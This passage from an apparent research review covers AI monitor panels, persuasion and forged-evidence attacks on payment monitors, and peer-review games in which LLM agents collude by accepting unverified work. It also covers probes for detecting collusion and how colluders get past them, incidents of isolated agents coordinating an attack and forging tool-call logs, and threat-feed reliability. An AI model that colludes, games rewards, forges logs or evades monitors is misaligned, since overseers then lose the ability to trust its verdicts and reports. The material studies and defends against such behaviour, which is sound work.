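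*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested newer models. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three judges worth about 1.4 independent ones. The correlation between a frontier judge and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six frontier judges raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but this did not fully make up for the small judges' lower accuracy. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority vote of the three strongest judges.

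The study also found that correlation can fail as a warning sign. The researchers changed the reference answers so that a vulnerable group of judges was wrong together more often. The majority's decisions became less reliable, yet the correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07. An operator who watched only this number would have concluded that the judges were becoming more independent.

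One experiment suggests that mixing models can help a great deal. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu tested panels that reviewed proposed changes to cloud systems. A single agent approved 18.5% of unsafe changes, a panel of copies of one model approved 21.0%, and a panel of different models with specialist roles approved 0.3%. When He and Yu simulated fully correlated failures, the mixed panel's rate rose to 8.4%.

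These figures do not isolate the effect of using different models, because the uniform panel used only a compact model while the mixed panel could include two frontier models. Roles also affected the results, with unsafe approvals rising to 14.8% when generic roles replaced the specialist ones. The specialists could also receive different data about the system, much as Zanolini's monitors read different sources. The scenarios were synthetic, and He and Yu discuss planted instructions but did not test them.

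### Why source predicted joint failure and family did not

Zanolini's results may seem to contradict the research on shared errors. In the confirmation, how often two monitors failed together under attack had a rank correlation of 0.70 with whether they read the same source, 0.01 with whether they belonged to the same model family, and −0.11 with how often they erred together without an attack.

Most of the conflict arises because the studies measured errors with different causes. The multiple-choice and judging studies measured mistakes that models make because a question is hard for them. Zanolini's task was easy, so the monitors made few such mistakes, and most errors came from material the attacker had supplied. Forged evidence misleads only the monitors that read the forged source, and it misleads all of them, so the experiment's design linked failures to sources. Persuasion worked across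 model families, so knowing that two monitors belonged to the same family added little to predictions of whether they would fail together.

The studies also agree more than the contrast suggests. Kim and colleagues, Kohli and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* all found that models from different companies share many errors. In the two studies of judges, pairs from the same family were only slightly more alike, or no more alike, than pairs from different families. Neither line of research supports buying from several suppliers as the main protection against joint failure.

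An operator therefore cannot learn from ordinary error logs which monitors will fail together under attack. The logs are still useful for harder checks without an attacker, such as judging whether a code change is safe. In those checks, shared blind spots may matter more than shared documents. A panel that faces both problems needs monitors that use different documents, as well as tests for errors its models share.

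### How far the payment results reach

The two-source rule applies to actions that someone can check against independent records, such as refunds, changes of bank details or requests for access. Those records can be scarce, as Pandey and colleagues found for sanctions entries and software packages. Zanolini did not test judgement calls, which may have no second record to check.

The study covers one kind of synthetic payment with fictional suppliers. Its finding that persuasion almost never gets a fraud approved may also depend on the monitors' instructions. Under an earlier version, which did not ask for a field-by-field comparison, the Llama monitor reading the vendor record approved six of 20 plain frauds without any attack. Zanolini changed the instructions before collecting any attack data, and acknowledges that the change plausibly produced this finding. Persuasion does work on other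 tasks. Zanolini cites work by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which persuasion led monitors of coding agents to let harmful actions pass.

The attackers were limited too. A small model wrote the attacks on the main panel, and the tailored attacks on Opus cost about $76, much less than a criminal might spend to get one large fraudulent payment through. Nobody tailored attacks to Astra or Argon, so their near-perfect resistance is weaker evidence of robustness than Opus's. Most of the frontier runs also used the lowest reasoning setting.

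Finally, each monitor sent its verdict to the gateway without communicating with the others, so the experiment could not show herding, poisoned shared memory or monitors that learn to collude. If the invoice readers shared their conclusions, a forged invoice might influence monitors that had never read it, and approvals from two sources would no longer be independent evidence.

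## Experiments on collusion between AI agents that check each other

Monitors that review each other's work for weeks and remember how earlier reviews turned out could learn to collude, unlike the isolated monitors in Zanolini's payment panel. Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested a small version of this arrangement in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, with no attacker and no instructions to collude.

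### The peer-review game

Two agents play ten episodes and remember all of them. Each episode has four steps:

1. Each agent solves its own task with software tools, for example deciding whether a function contains a bug. A log records every tool call.
2. The agents exchange messages for five rounds, with at most 200 characters per message.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule allows it to accept only if it has received the other's complete, unaltered log.
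4. Each agent learns whether the verdicts were right and writes a private note for later episodes. Every right verdict earns both agents 10 points.

The logs are usually 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, and five messages together hold only 1,000. An agent therefore never receives the log and can follow the rule only by rejecting the work. The agents are told to maximise their reward while complying with the rule, but in about 94% of runs across ten models, both agents accepted each other's work without the log in at least one episode.

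*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) traces how this happens. In the first episode, an agent follows the rule and rejects the other's work, then learns that the work was correct and its verdict was wrong. After a few such episodes, it writes a note such as "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing". It accepts in the next episode and learns that it was right. In the transcripts that Shi and colleagues released, 98 of 100 agents running Qwen3.6 wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted work without the log. Agents that had been rejecting switched to accepting in 64% of cases after such a note and in 11% after other notes.

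### Why blind acceptance pays

Suppose the other agent's work is correct with probability *p*. A reviewer that has not seen the log earns on average

- 10*p* points for its verdict if it accepts,
- 10(1 − *p*) points if it rejects.

Blind acceptance earns more points than following the rule whenever *p* is above one half. The model that Luo and colleagues studied most closely solved about 87% of its tasks, so blind acceptance earned 8.7 points per verdict, compared with 1.3 for following the rule.

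An obvious remedy is a penalty for accepting faulty work. Luo and colleagues calculated how large it would have to be on a scale where a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. If accepting faulty work costs a further λ, the expected rewards without the log are

accept: *p* − (1 − *p*)(1 + λ),

reject: (1 − *p*) − *p*.

Rejecting earns more only if λ is greater than (4*p* − 2) / (1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.87, this threshold is about 11, or 11 times the reward for a right verdict. In the game itself, where a right verdict earns 10 points and a wrong one earns nothing, the equivalent penalty is about 57 points.

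The penalty must grow as the agents improve, to 36 at *p* = 0.95 and 196 at *p* = 0.99. A blind reviewer with a more accurate partner receives more rewards and fewer penalties, so each penalty has to outweigh more rewards.

Penalizing every acceptance without the log, whether or not the work turns out to be correct, avoids this problem. In the game, the penalty only has to exceed 10(2*p* − 1) points, which is 7.4 at *p* = 0.87 and at most 10. The operator then has to check whether the log arrived, but doesn't need to know how accurate the agents are.

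The same arithmetic applies to payment monitors that review each other. If 99% of the payments that monitor 1 clears are honest, monitor 2 can approve them all unread and be right 99% of the time. Its trust score will rise if the score is based on counts of right and wrong verdicts. Planting disguised frauds as tests lowers the score, but if right and wrong verdicts count equally, planted frauds would have to make up nearly half of all cases before blind approval stopped raising the score.

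The incentive does not fully determine what a model does. On the ten task sequences that Luo and colleagues used for comparison, Gemma 4 31B solved 86% of its tasks, and its agents both accepted without the log in 14% of episodes. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91.5%, and its agents both accepted without the log in 82% of episodes. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest rate of such episodes, 85%, although it solved fewer tasks than Gemma.

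### What ends collusion once it has formed

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested whether collusion stops when the reason for it is gone. The experiments used the same game with code-checking tasks and two rounds of messages instead of five. Cahyono let pairs play until both agents had accepted without the log in two episodes, saved their full history, and resumed play from it several times with one change each time. Most of the study's 1,325 runs came from 45 such histories, 15 from each of three models. Since each comparison starts from the same history, differences between the variants do not come from how the collusion began.

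The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted without the log:

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, no notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
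| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude, so the reward was necessary to start the behaviour but not to continue it. The 10-point penalty applied to every acceptance without the log. By the calculation above, this is enough to make rejection the better verdict for each agent, although two agents that both accept could still earn more than two that both reject. Most pairs kept accepting. An audit message that named the violation helped much more than the penalty alone, but the effect was large only with GPT-6-Luna.

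Cahyono also resumed histories from before the first joint acceptance, when most verdicts on record were rejections, under a new rule that allowed verdicts based on a summary. The first verdict was an acceptance in 88 of 90 cases, so the agents were not simply repeating their last verdict. They dropped the habit of rejecting as soon as the rule changed, even though they kept accepting after the reward had stopped.

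**Replacing one agent.** Cahyono replaced one agent with a newcomer by wiping its memory. When the reward had stopped, the newcomer never accepted without the log, so the pair no longer colluded. The remaining agent still accepted in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. When the reward continued, collusion often returned. It returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new, and in 13 of 15 Gemini runs, compared with 4 of 15. All the DeepSeek pairs colluded either way. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 pairs in which the newcomer ran a different model.

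**Wiping memory.** Once the reward had stopped, deleting the whole history ended collusion in every pair. Deleting only the messages, the private notes or the reasons given for verdicts ended it in just one of the nine combinations of model and deleted part, when GPT-6-Luna lost its past messages. A small further test suggests that letting old records expire could also end collusion. When five GPT-6-Luna pairs remembered only their last five episodes, collusion faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory, and it was gone by the sixth episode after the reward stopped.

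Cahyono then lifted the message limit, told the agents that complete logs would now fit, and planted faults in one agent's work. Agents that had been colluding accepted the faulty work in 2 of 135 cases, and agents with wiped memories accepted it in none. This was the most effective change that left the agents' memories intact.

It may not restore the rule itself, however, because this test measured how many faults reviewers accepted, not whether they waited for the whole log. When Luo and colleagues ran the game with room for the full log from the start, their untrained agents still accepted without a verbatim copy in 47.5% of verdicts, or 35% under a more lenient comparison that ignored formatting.

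All of Cahyono's histories came from pairs that had colluded within ten episodes, so pairs that take longer to start colluding may stop more easily. The type of task also seems to matter. In five GPT-6-Luna pairs that searched databases instead of checking code, the notice that rewards had stopped reduced collusion to one of 25 episodes.

### Training agents to wait for the evidence

Luo and colleagues left the game unchanged and trained the model, Qwen3.6-27B, with a reward that depends on whether the reviewer received the full log. With the full log, a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. Without it, accepting loses 1 and rejecting earns 0, even if the work later proves correct. Rejecting is therefore always the better choice when the log is missing, however accurate the other agent is. A reviewer that rejects everything still does worse than one that obtains the log and judges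 correctly.

During training the agents went on receiving the game's misleading feedback. The training reward affected only how the researchers adjusted the weights. It covered verdicts, messages and private notes, and a separate reward covered the agent's own task. After 192 interactions of six episodes each, the researchers tested the model on ten new sequences of ten episodes:

| | Before training | After training |
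|---|---|---|
| Both agents accept without the log | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Single verdicts that accept without the log | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Own tasks solved | 87.0% | 86.5% |

The 95% interval for the change in task success runs from −5.2 to +4.0 points, so a small loss remains possible. The separate reward for the agent's own task seems to have protected task success. After a third of the training, a version without that reward solved 80.8% of its tasks, compared with 86.7% for the full method.

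Training did not make the agents reject everything. In games where the log could be sent and did arrive, they accepted 92.3% of the time, almost exactly as often as before. They also remained careful when paired with an untrained partner, accepting without the log in 8.5% of verdicts, while the partner did so in 69%. Collusion stayed at or below 1.7% when the researchers reworded the rule or halved or doubled the message limit.

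Training changed how the agents responded to being told they were wrong. After such feedback, untrained agents wrote a note relaxing the rule in 78% of cases, and trained agents did so in 32%. Untrained agents acted on these notes in the next episode 72% of the time, compared with 9% for trained agents.

Every test used the same game and the same basic rule, so the results don't show whether the training would carry over to a different check. The method also depends on testing the evidence in a way the agents cannot influence. A program can verify that a log arrived in full or that a payment matches a bank record, but it has no similar way to verify that a reviewer has thought carefully about an ambiguous contract.

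### Reading collusion from the agents' internal activity

Operators who cannot prevent collusion may still be able to detect it. Agents can hide an agreement in ordinary conversation, so an Oxford-led group (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) looked instead at activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* describes 50 scenarios in which a committee of four agents votes. In half the runs, some agents received private instructions and a private channel for steering the vote.

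The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that gives each agent a score for how much its activations resemble a colluder's. They then combined the four scores in several ways. One method takes the highest score. Another ranks the scores from *s*₁, the highest, to *s*₄ and computes

(*s*₁ + *s*₂)/2 − (*s*₃ + *s*₄)/2,

which is large when two agents stand apart from the rest. A third ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another.

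The researchers report results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the committee runs, the AUROC was 1.00 for all four open-weight models. The harder test was a blackjack game in which one agent counts cards and signals the count to a partner through table talk, in a code the two invented beforehand. Without retraining, the best method for each model reached 0.99 to 1.00. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* says that Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every game when the researchers asked it to look for suspicious behaviour in the conversation.

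Results were weaker on six other kinds of task, such as sabotaged code reviews. On Llama 3.1 70B, with a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, the best method caught 38% of colluding runs. No method was best on every model and task, so an operator would have to choose one without knowing which would work.

A probe of this kind needs labelled examples of collusion. Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, detect collusion without labels by translating activations into words the model is likely to output and looking for pairs of agents that share concepts with each other but not with the rest. Their method reached an average AUROC of 0.921 on the committee runs, compared with 0.993 for the trained probes. On the six other kinds of task it fell to 0.519, close to guessing. The method assumes that all the agents run the same model and have the same role.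 Those tasks did not meet this assumption, and many networks of companies would not either.

### What the detectors detect

In all these tests, the colluders had received an instruction to collude and the honest agents had not. A detector could therefore score well by recognising the instruction, whatever the agent then decided. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* with 2,500 committee runs and 1,476 code-review runs, in groups of three to eight agents. Some agents received the colluders' instruction along with a note saying that they had declined, and then refused to take part.

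The published probe recipe did not separate colluders from these refusers, with an AUROC of 0.46. A reconstruction of another detector, AcMAS, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe with refusers among the honest examples, and it separated the two groups perfectly. When they removed the instruction and the private messages from the model's context, the AUROC fell to 0.61. Replications on code review and on two other models gave values between 0.75 and 0.80, so the instruction accounts for most, but not all, of the signal.

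They describe two further pitfalls:

- Scoring a run after the vote gives away the answer. A rule that flags any vote for the colluders' option, with no access to the model, had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote and detected nothing before it.
- A comparison with monitors that read the conversation can be misleading, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued for the chosen option in public before the vote. The best reader of the agents' public positions that Mohsin and Rahman could build caught 5% of attempts at 1% false alarms. Their probe caught 86%, mostly because it had access to the instruction.

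To isolate the decision to collude, the researchers gave agents identical instructions and left each free to join or refuse. A probe trained on these choices still had an AUROC of 0.73 when the instruction was removed. It was a weak alarm, catching at best 45% of attempts at a false alarm rate of 1%. More examples did not improve it.

A detector that recognises hidden instructions is still useful if an attacker has planted such an instruction in a monitor that the operator cannot otherwise inspect. It might also help when the goal is in the model's weights. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned some agents to pursue the colluders' goal without any instruction, and their probe separated these agents from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995. At the threshold set earlier, though, it also flagged more than a fifth of the honest runs. When the researchers told colluders about the monitor and asked them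 to get past it, the detection rate at the same threshold fell from 87% to 55%.

Neither team's probes worked well when nobody had asked the agents to collude. Rose and colleagues ran the peer-review game and found at least one unverified acceptance in 229 of 480 episodes. Their five methods had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.73. Mohsin and Rahman's probe scored 0.50 on the episodes that Shi and colleagues had released.

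The two teams disagree about what the text reveals. A simple classifier based on word counts reached 0.89 in Mohsin and Rahman's test, because the agents discussed their arrangement openly in their messages. Rose and colleagues found stated collusion in only 2 of 229 episodes, but they used different runs, and their language-model judge examined the reasons for verdicts and the private notes, not the messages. The judge was also checking for reasoning about collusion, so it could easily miss notes like those Luo and colleagues describe, which usually argue that the rule is impractical.

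An operator needs neither kind of detector in this game, because matching text can show whether a log arrived. Luo and colleagues cut each log into 50-character pieces and counted it as received if at least 99% of the pieces appeared word for word in the messages. Any acceptance without such a match breaks the rule, regardless of the agent's reasoning. The check sometimes rejects a complete log that is in a different format, but the operator can correct that by standardising the format.

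### Whether a habit counts as collusion

A common definition of collusion requires a secret agreement, an intention to work together and a benefit at someone else's expense. By that standard, many pairs in the peer-review game did not collude. Rose and colleagues use a broader definition, under which a group colludes if its members have communicated and all take the harmful action. They leave out intent because the damage is the same without it, and because it isn't clear that language models have consistent aims.

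The broader definition of collusion is the useful one for a network that counts approvals, because approvals given without checking provide no evidence, whether the reviewers agreed not to check or each fell into the habit alone. The harm can be substantial. In Luo and colleagues' games, the untrained reviewers rejected only a quarter of the defective work they saw.

Cahyono's results nevertheless look more like two matching habits than a conspiracy. The remaining agent kept accepting unverified work from a stranger, so its behaviour did not depend on a particular partner. When an auditor asked GPT-6-Luna agents whether the log had arrived, and said that their partner would lose 10 points if they honestly answered "no", none of their 60 answers was a lie. They also followed a new rule that they could satisfy. Cahyono thinks the agents adapted reasonably to an impossible rule when they first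 accepted unverified work, and that the real problem is that they continued after the reward stopped.

Five of the 15 Gemini histories began with an explicit agreement between the agents, and this kind of collusion can be harder to undo. Deleting past messages reduced collusion to 22% of episodes in the ten pairs where an agent had relaxed the rule privately, but left it at 96% in the five pairs with an agreement. The agreement had probably been repeated elsewhere in the agents' memory. An operator who finds collusion should therefore check how it began before deciding what to delete.

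### From two agents to larger networks

The incentive calculation concerns a single verdict, so it holds for any number of reviewers whose rewards have the same form. The rates are harder to extend to larger networks. One careful reviewer is enough to prevent joint acceptance in a pair, but if a network of ten needs seven approvals, at least four reviewers must withhold theirs. A larger network may also contain more reviewers who object, and nobody has yet run this game with ten agents to see which effect is stronger.

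Shared memory could make the problem worse. In the game, each agent has to conclude on its own, over several episodes of misleading feedback, that summaries are good enough. If monitors pooled their notes, one agent's conclusion could reach all of them at once. Newcomers would then start with that conclusion, whereas Cahyono's newcomers always began by rejecting.

Finding colluders in a larger group of agents is not necessarily harder. Ten agents can form 1,013 groups of two or more, but if each agent has a separate suspicion score, the most suspicious group of any given size is the agents with the highest scores. Mohsin and Rahman used this shortcut and compared four ways of combining the scores, two of which worked about equally well for two to seven colluders. The practical obstacle is that a company renting a model through an online service cannot read its activations, so only the provider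 could run the detector.

Two incidents show that agents can coordinate in much larger numbers. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a security evaluation, which were meant to be isolated from one another, used a package repository as a message board, and around 700 of them joined an attack on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, according to Molinari and Bettineschi, 100 agents at Google DeepMind coordinated to cheat on an evaluation. These agents were not reviewing each other's work, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often monitors would collude. The July incident does resemble the game in one respect, because the evaluator METR found that the agents were trying to get a scoring program to pass tasks that could not be solved.

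METR also found that some of the agents had forged tool calls in their own transcripts. If monitors accept each other's logs as evidence, the tools themselves should sign the log entries and store them where no agent can change them.

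## Measurements of shared threat intelligence in use

The collusion experiments involved a few agents and lasted at most a few dozen verdicts. Security companies have pooled alerts for many years, and researchers have measured how often the shared alerts agree, how late they arrive and how many are plainly wrong. These measurements come from working systems, but few involve a known attacker.

### From a shared alert to an automatic block

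A typical alert names a file, an internet address or a domain. Files are identified by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from their contents. A hash always refers to the same contents, so a correct alert about a file stays correct, but an address can pass from a criminal to an innocent customer within days. Members also share written reports on how particular attackers work, often with a list of alerts attached.

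When a receiver's security tools find a match, they either warn an analyst or block it automatically. *Decaying Indicators of Compromise* (Iklody, Wagener and colleagues, 2018) mentions accounting software that gets the bank accounts of money mules (people who pass on stolen money) from MISP and warns accountants about transfers to them. If the software blocked these transfers automatically, one false alert could stop an honest payment, as monitor 10's alert about the parts supplier did.

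### Antivirus engines that nearly always agree

VirusTotal is an online service that scans submitted files with more than 70 antivirus engines. Its users often treat the results as votes. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) identified 93 research papers that explained how they used the service. Of these, 82 labeled a file malicious once a certain number of engines flagged it, and 50 of those required only one engine.

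To test such rules, Zhu and colleagues had VirusTotal rescan 14,423 Windows programs, all new to the service, every day for more than a year. The labels they tracked from 65 engines changed about 2.6 million times. About 68% of these changes belonged to brief swings in which an engine reversed its label the next day. With a threshold of one engine, 42% of the files changed their overall verdict at some point during the year, compared with only 3% with a threshold of two. Requiring a second engine therefore made the verdicts much more stable, though not necessarily correct.

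Sixteen of the engines fell into five groups, with almost identical label histories within each group. The largest group consisted of BitDefender, GData, ESET-NOD32, Ad-Aware, Emsisoft and MicroWorld-eScan. On average, two engines in this group had nearly the same history on 98% of the files. That figure overstates the link somewhat, because most engines agree about files that look harmless to everyone. But on one file shown in detail, five of the six changed their labels on the same days.

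If the six share an error, they can meet a threshold of five votes on their own. *MalDICT* (2023), a collection of malware datasets, lists 11 products that use BitDefender's engine to some degree, often alongside their own detection methods. Common ownership or licensing also explains three of the other groups that Zhu and colleagues found. The reason is less obvious for the last group, which combined two McAfee products with engines from Microsoft and Cyren.

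### How much of the agreement is copying

Zhu and colleagues also looked for engines that follow others. They measured the influence of engine A on engine B as

influence = changes by A that B repeated within a week / all changes by A,

counting only changes on the same file and in the same direction. AegisLab, F-Secure, Comodo and Arcabit followed many other engines, but no engine led all the rest.

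This is a sign of copying but not proof, because two companies may receive the same sample and finish analysing it a day apart. The measure also doesn't correct for how often B changes its labels. AegisLab changed its labels most often, 359,221 times or about 25 times per file, and F-Secure second most often, so both would often have followed another engine by chance.

Joyce, Raff and Nicholas (2022), in *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time*, questioned how much direct links can explain. By direct links they mean shared ownership and licensing as well as copying. They analysed 25 million VirusTotal reports from 2006 to 2016, covering 93 engines. Their method gives each engine several strengths, *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, and models the agreement between engines *i* and *j* as a sum of products:

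agreement(*i*, *j*) ≈ *r*₁(*i*) × *r*₁(*j*) + *r*₂(*i*) × *r*₂(*j*) + …

The method keeps adding products until the next one would explain less than 0.1% of the total. The products explained about 61% of the agreement over the whole period, and an average of 74% when the researchers modelled each month separately. Joyce and colleagues conclude that direct links explain less than the industry had assumed.

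Even 61% may be too high. If two engines work independently, and one detects 80% of malware and the other 90%, they will agree on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the files in a collection of malware like the one in this study. Because this figure is a sum of two products, the method could attribute all of this agreement to a direct link that doesn't exist.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Zhu and colleagues found 16 engines that were nearly interchangeable, but the other 49 formed no such groups. They could see which engine changed its label first but not why. Joyce and colleagues had only one scan of each file, so they couldn't see the order of label changes. Neither study can show how common copying is. An experiment with planted false labels comes closer. The next section covers Kaspersky's attempt at one, along with other incidents.

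### Why the cause matters for counting votes

Products that license the same engine should share one vote, and public records are often enough to identify them. *ClarAVy* (2025), a tool for naming malware families, counts linked products once when they give the same label. Copied labels should also count only once, but they are harder to recognise, and the links can change. Joyce and colleagues found that many engines suddenly moved away from the general pattern in April and May 2011, but could not establish why. A list of linked engines may therefore be out of date within months.

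Engines can also make the same mistake without any link between them. Zhu and colleagues took two harmless programs and disguised their code with tools that legitimate companies use to prevent copying. About three-quarters of the engines raised false alarms on the 80 resulting files, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of the files. These engines probably treated the disguise as evidence of malware. The engines that flagged most of the files included AVG, McAfee, Microsoft, Sophos and Symantec, each of which at least one earlier paper had picked as especially trustworthy. Giving reputable engines extra weight would have made this error worse, although a test based on two programs can't show how often that happens.

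Finally, engines may agree because each has correctly found malware. More detailed verdicts can help to separate these cases. *A Large Scale Study and Classification of VirusTotal Reports* (2022) compares scanners that check web addresses. If two scanners agree that an address is harmful but one calls it phishing and the other malware, they may have examined different signals, so both votes could count. If their detailed labels also match, the scanners are more likely to be linked. A network of AI monitors could also record which alerts each monitor had received before it gave its verdict. The operator would then know which monitors could have copied an alert, while outside observers of VirusTotal have to guess this from the dates.

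### How little threat feeds overlap

A threat feed lists whatever its contributors happened to see, whereas every engine on VirusTotal examines the same file. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2019), by Li, Dunn and colleagues, compared 47 feeds of harmful addresses and eight of file hashes over almost eight months. For *A different cup of TI?* (2020), Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues gained access to two leading commercial providers and four free lists. Such commercial services cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a newer system that collects alerts from social media, and compares 31 days of those alerts with six public feeds.

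| Alerts | Share also listed elsewhere | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses that scan the internet for targets | 27% | Li and colleagues |
| Addresses that try out passwords | 12% | Li and colleagues |
| Addresses in four other categories | under 3% | Li and colleagues |
| First paid provider's alerts, in the second's feed | 13% | Bouwman and colleagues |
| Second paid provider's alerts, in the first's feed | 1.3% | Bouwman and colleagues |
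| Both paid providers, same 22 groups of attackers | 2.5–4% | Bouwman and colleagues |
| Two free address lists, each in the other | 78% and 83% | Bouwman and colleagues |
| Social-media alerts, in each of six public feeds | 0.4–17% | *TIBlender* |

Different specialities cannot explain all of this, because both paid providers claimed to track the same 22 groups. Each provider seems to see a different small part of those groups' activity.

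Li and colleagues estimated what share of the addresses scanning the internet appears in threat intelligence feeds. They used a network telescope, a block of more than 16 million mostly unused addresses where almost any traffic is suspicious. Over three months, it recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses. All the scanning feeds together listed less than 2% of them, and only about 10% of those that had probed more than 10,000 telescope addresses in a day.

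### Late alerts and wrong alerts

Most of the scanning feeds listed an address a median of one to three days after the telescope first recorded it, and the slowest took almost nine days. When the two paid providers did list the same item, the later one was more than a month behind on average, but that average comes from only 44 alerts. TIBlender was first with 18.7% of the 1,126 alerts it had in common with public feeds. Sharing can therefore help against an attacker who reuses the same address or account for weeks, but it helps much less against one who uses a new account for every fraud.

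Nobody has a complete list of the truth against which to check a feed. Li and colleagues looked instead for entries that were clearly mistaken or would cause trouble if a firewall blocked them:

- 33 of the 47 address feeds contained addresses that were not reachable on the internet, and in 13 feeds these made up more than 1% of new entries. One spam feed reached 79%, probably on purpose, since some spam lists include unused addresses that criminals own.
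- 21 feeds contained addresses of popular websites, among them GitHub, Dropbox and Bing.
- One paid malware feed listed 3,489 addresses of content delivery networks, which serve many unrelated websites from the same machines.
- The largest file feed, from Facebook's exchange, included more than 1,000 hashes of known software. The harmless programs that turned up in the file feeds included versions of Microsoft Office and the Windows calculator.

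Popular websites and known software made up only a small share of the entries, but a single bad entry could cut a company's programmers off from GitHub if the company automatically blocks every listed address. Larger feeds were not consistently better or worse than smaller ones, so a feed's size does not indicate whether it is safe to use for automatic blocking.

### Too little agreement, or too much

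A cautious receiver could block only addresses that appear in at least two feeds. With these feeds, that rule would discard 73% of the scanning addresses and more than 97% of the addresses in four other categories. Many of the discarded alerts would be true, since the telescope had recorded 85% of the addresses in the scanning feeds.

When two feeds overlap heavily, one may have copied the other. Copying may explain why two free lists share about 80% of their entries. One of them, AlienVault, gathers entries from a community of users, and Bouwman and colleagues chose the other because free sources often reuse its contents. Li and colleagues tried to detect copying between two feeds of password attackers. The larger feed, Badips, contained 93% of the smaller one's addresses and had listed 88% of the shared ones first. Badips can't have taken most of them from the smaller feed, but the smaller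 feed may have copied Badips, or both may have recorded the same attackers independently.

Some software still treats the number of feeds listing an entry as corroboration. *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (2026) describes an e-mail filter that does this with five feeds. Three of them, URLhaus, ThreatFox and MalwareBazaar, come from one organisation, abuse.ch, so two listings may not come from independent observers. The filter also keeps the higher risk score when an entry's score changes, so if a feed lowers the score of a doubtful entry without removing it, the correction has no effect.

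Direct evidence is a better check on an alert than a second alert. In one scanning feed, 96% of the addresses appeared in no other feed of that type, which would be unremarkable on its own. But the telescope had recorded only 8% of the feed's addresses, compared with more than 85% for five of the others. The feed may specialise in scanners that a telescope misses, or it may contain many errors, so an operator has reason to investigate. For a payment alert, the equivalent check is the bank's own record of who holds the account, which an attacker can't change by publishing the same claim in another feed.

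### Scores that fall with time

Receivers don't have to accept or reject an alert outright. In the model that Iklody and colleagues propose for MISP, each alert starts with a base score between 0 and 100:

base score = *w* × tags + (100 − *w*) × source confidence.

The tags are labels attached to the alert, such as "fairly confident", converted to a number between 0 and 1. The source confidence, also between 0 and 1, expresses how far the receiver trusts the producer. The weight *w* divides the score between the two. The score then falls with the time *t* since the last sighting, which is a report that someone has encountered the threat:

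score = base score × (1 − (*t*/τ)^(1/δ)).

The score reaches zero at time τ. A high δ makes most of the fall happen early, and a low δ keeps the score high until shortly before τ.

Suppose monitor 10 publishes its false alert about the supplier and tags it "completely confident", which counts as 1. The receiver trusts monitor 10 at 0.6 and gives both parts equal weight, so the base score is 50 × 1 + 50 × 0.6 = 80. If τ is seven days, the score develops as follows:

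| Days since last sighting | δ = 1.8 | δ = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 53 | 78 |
| 2 | 40 | 72 |
| 4 | 21 | 51 |
| 6 | 7 | 20 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 |

A receiver that blocks payments while the score is at least 50 would block the supplier for a little over one day with the first setting and about four days with the second. Iklody and colleagues use a δ of 0.55 in an example about a hacked web server, whose score they want to halve after two days. With that value, their formula gives a score of 72 after two days. Halving the score requires a δ of about 1.8, and 0.55 is the corresponding value of 1/δ. In their other example, which is correct, a malware hash with a τ of 60 days and a δ of 0.3 loses half its score only after 48 days.

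Expiry limits the harm from a false alert even if nobody notices the error, but it also lets a patient criminal wait until a genuine alert has faded. The scheme has two further weaknesses when a producer is dishonest. First, in the example, 50 of the 80 points come from a tag that monitor 10 chose, so the alert would still start at 50 if the receiver had no trust in monitor 10. Second, each sighting resets the score to its base value, and some detection systems send a sighting automatically when an alert matches. If the payment monitors did so, each attempt to pay the supplier would count as a new sighting of the fraudster, and a supplier with weekly invoices might never get off the list.

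People could break this loop by reporting the false alarm, but such reports were rare in the community that Iklody and colleagues describe. In January 2018, the community had 845 member organisations and more than a million shared data points. Members and their tools had recorded 10,219 sightings, including 30 confirmed false positives. Few members probably reported errors, although it is also possible that the alerts were remarkably accurate.

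The model was work in progress, and the researchers left open how a receiver should learn a producer's trustworthiness from its record. They also noted that an alert may pass through several MISP installations before it arrives, so the receiver may know little about who produced it.

### Whether receivers use the scores

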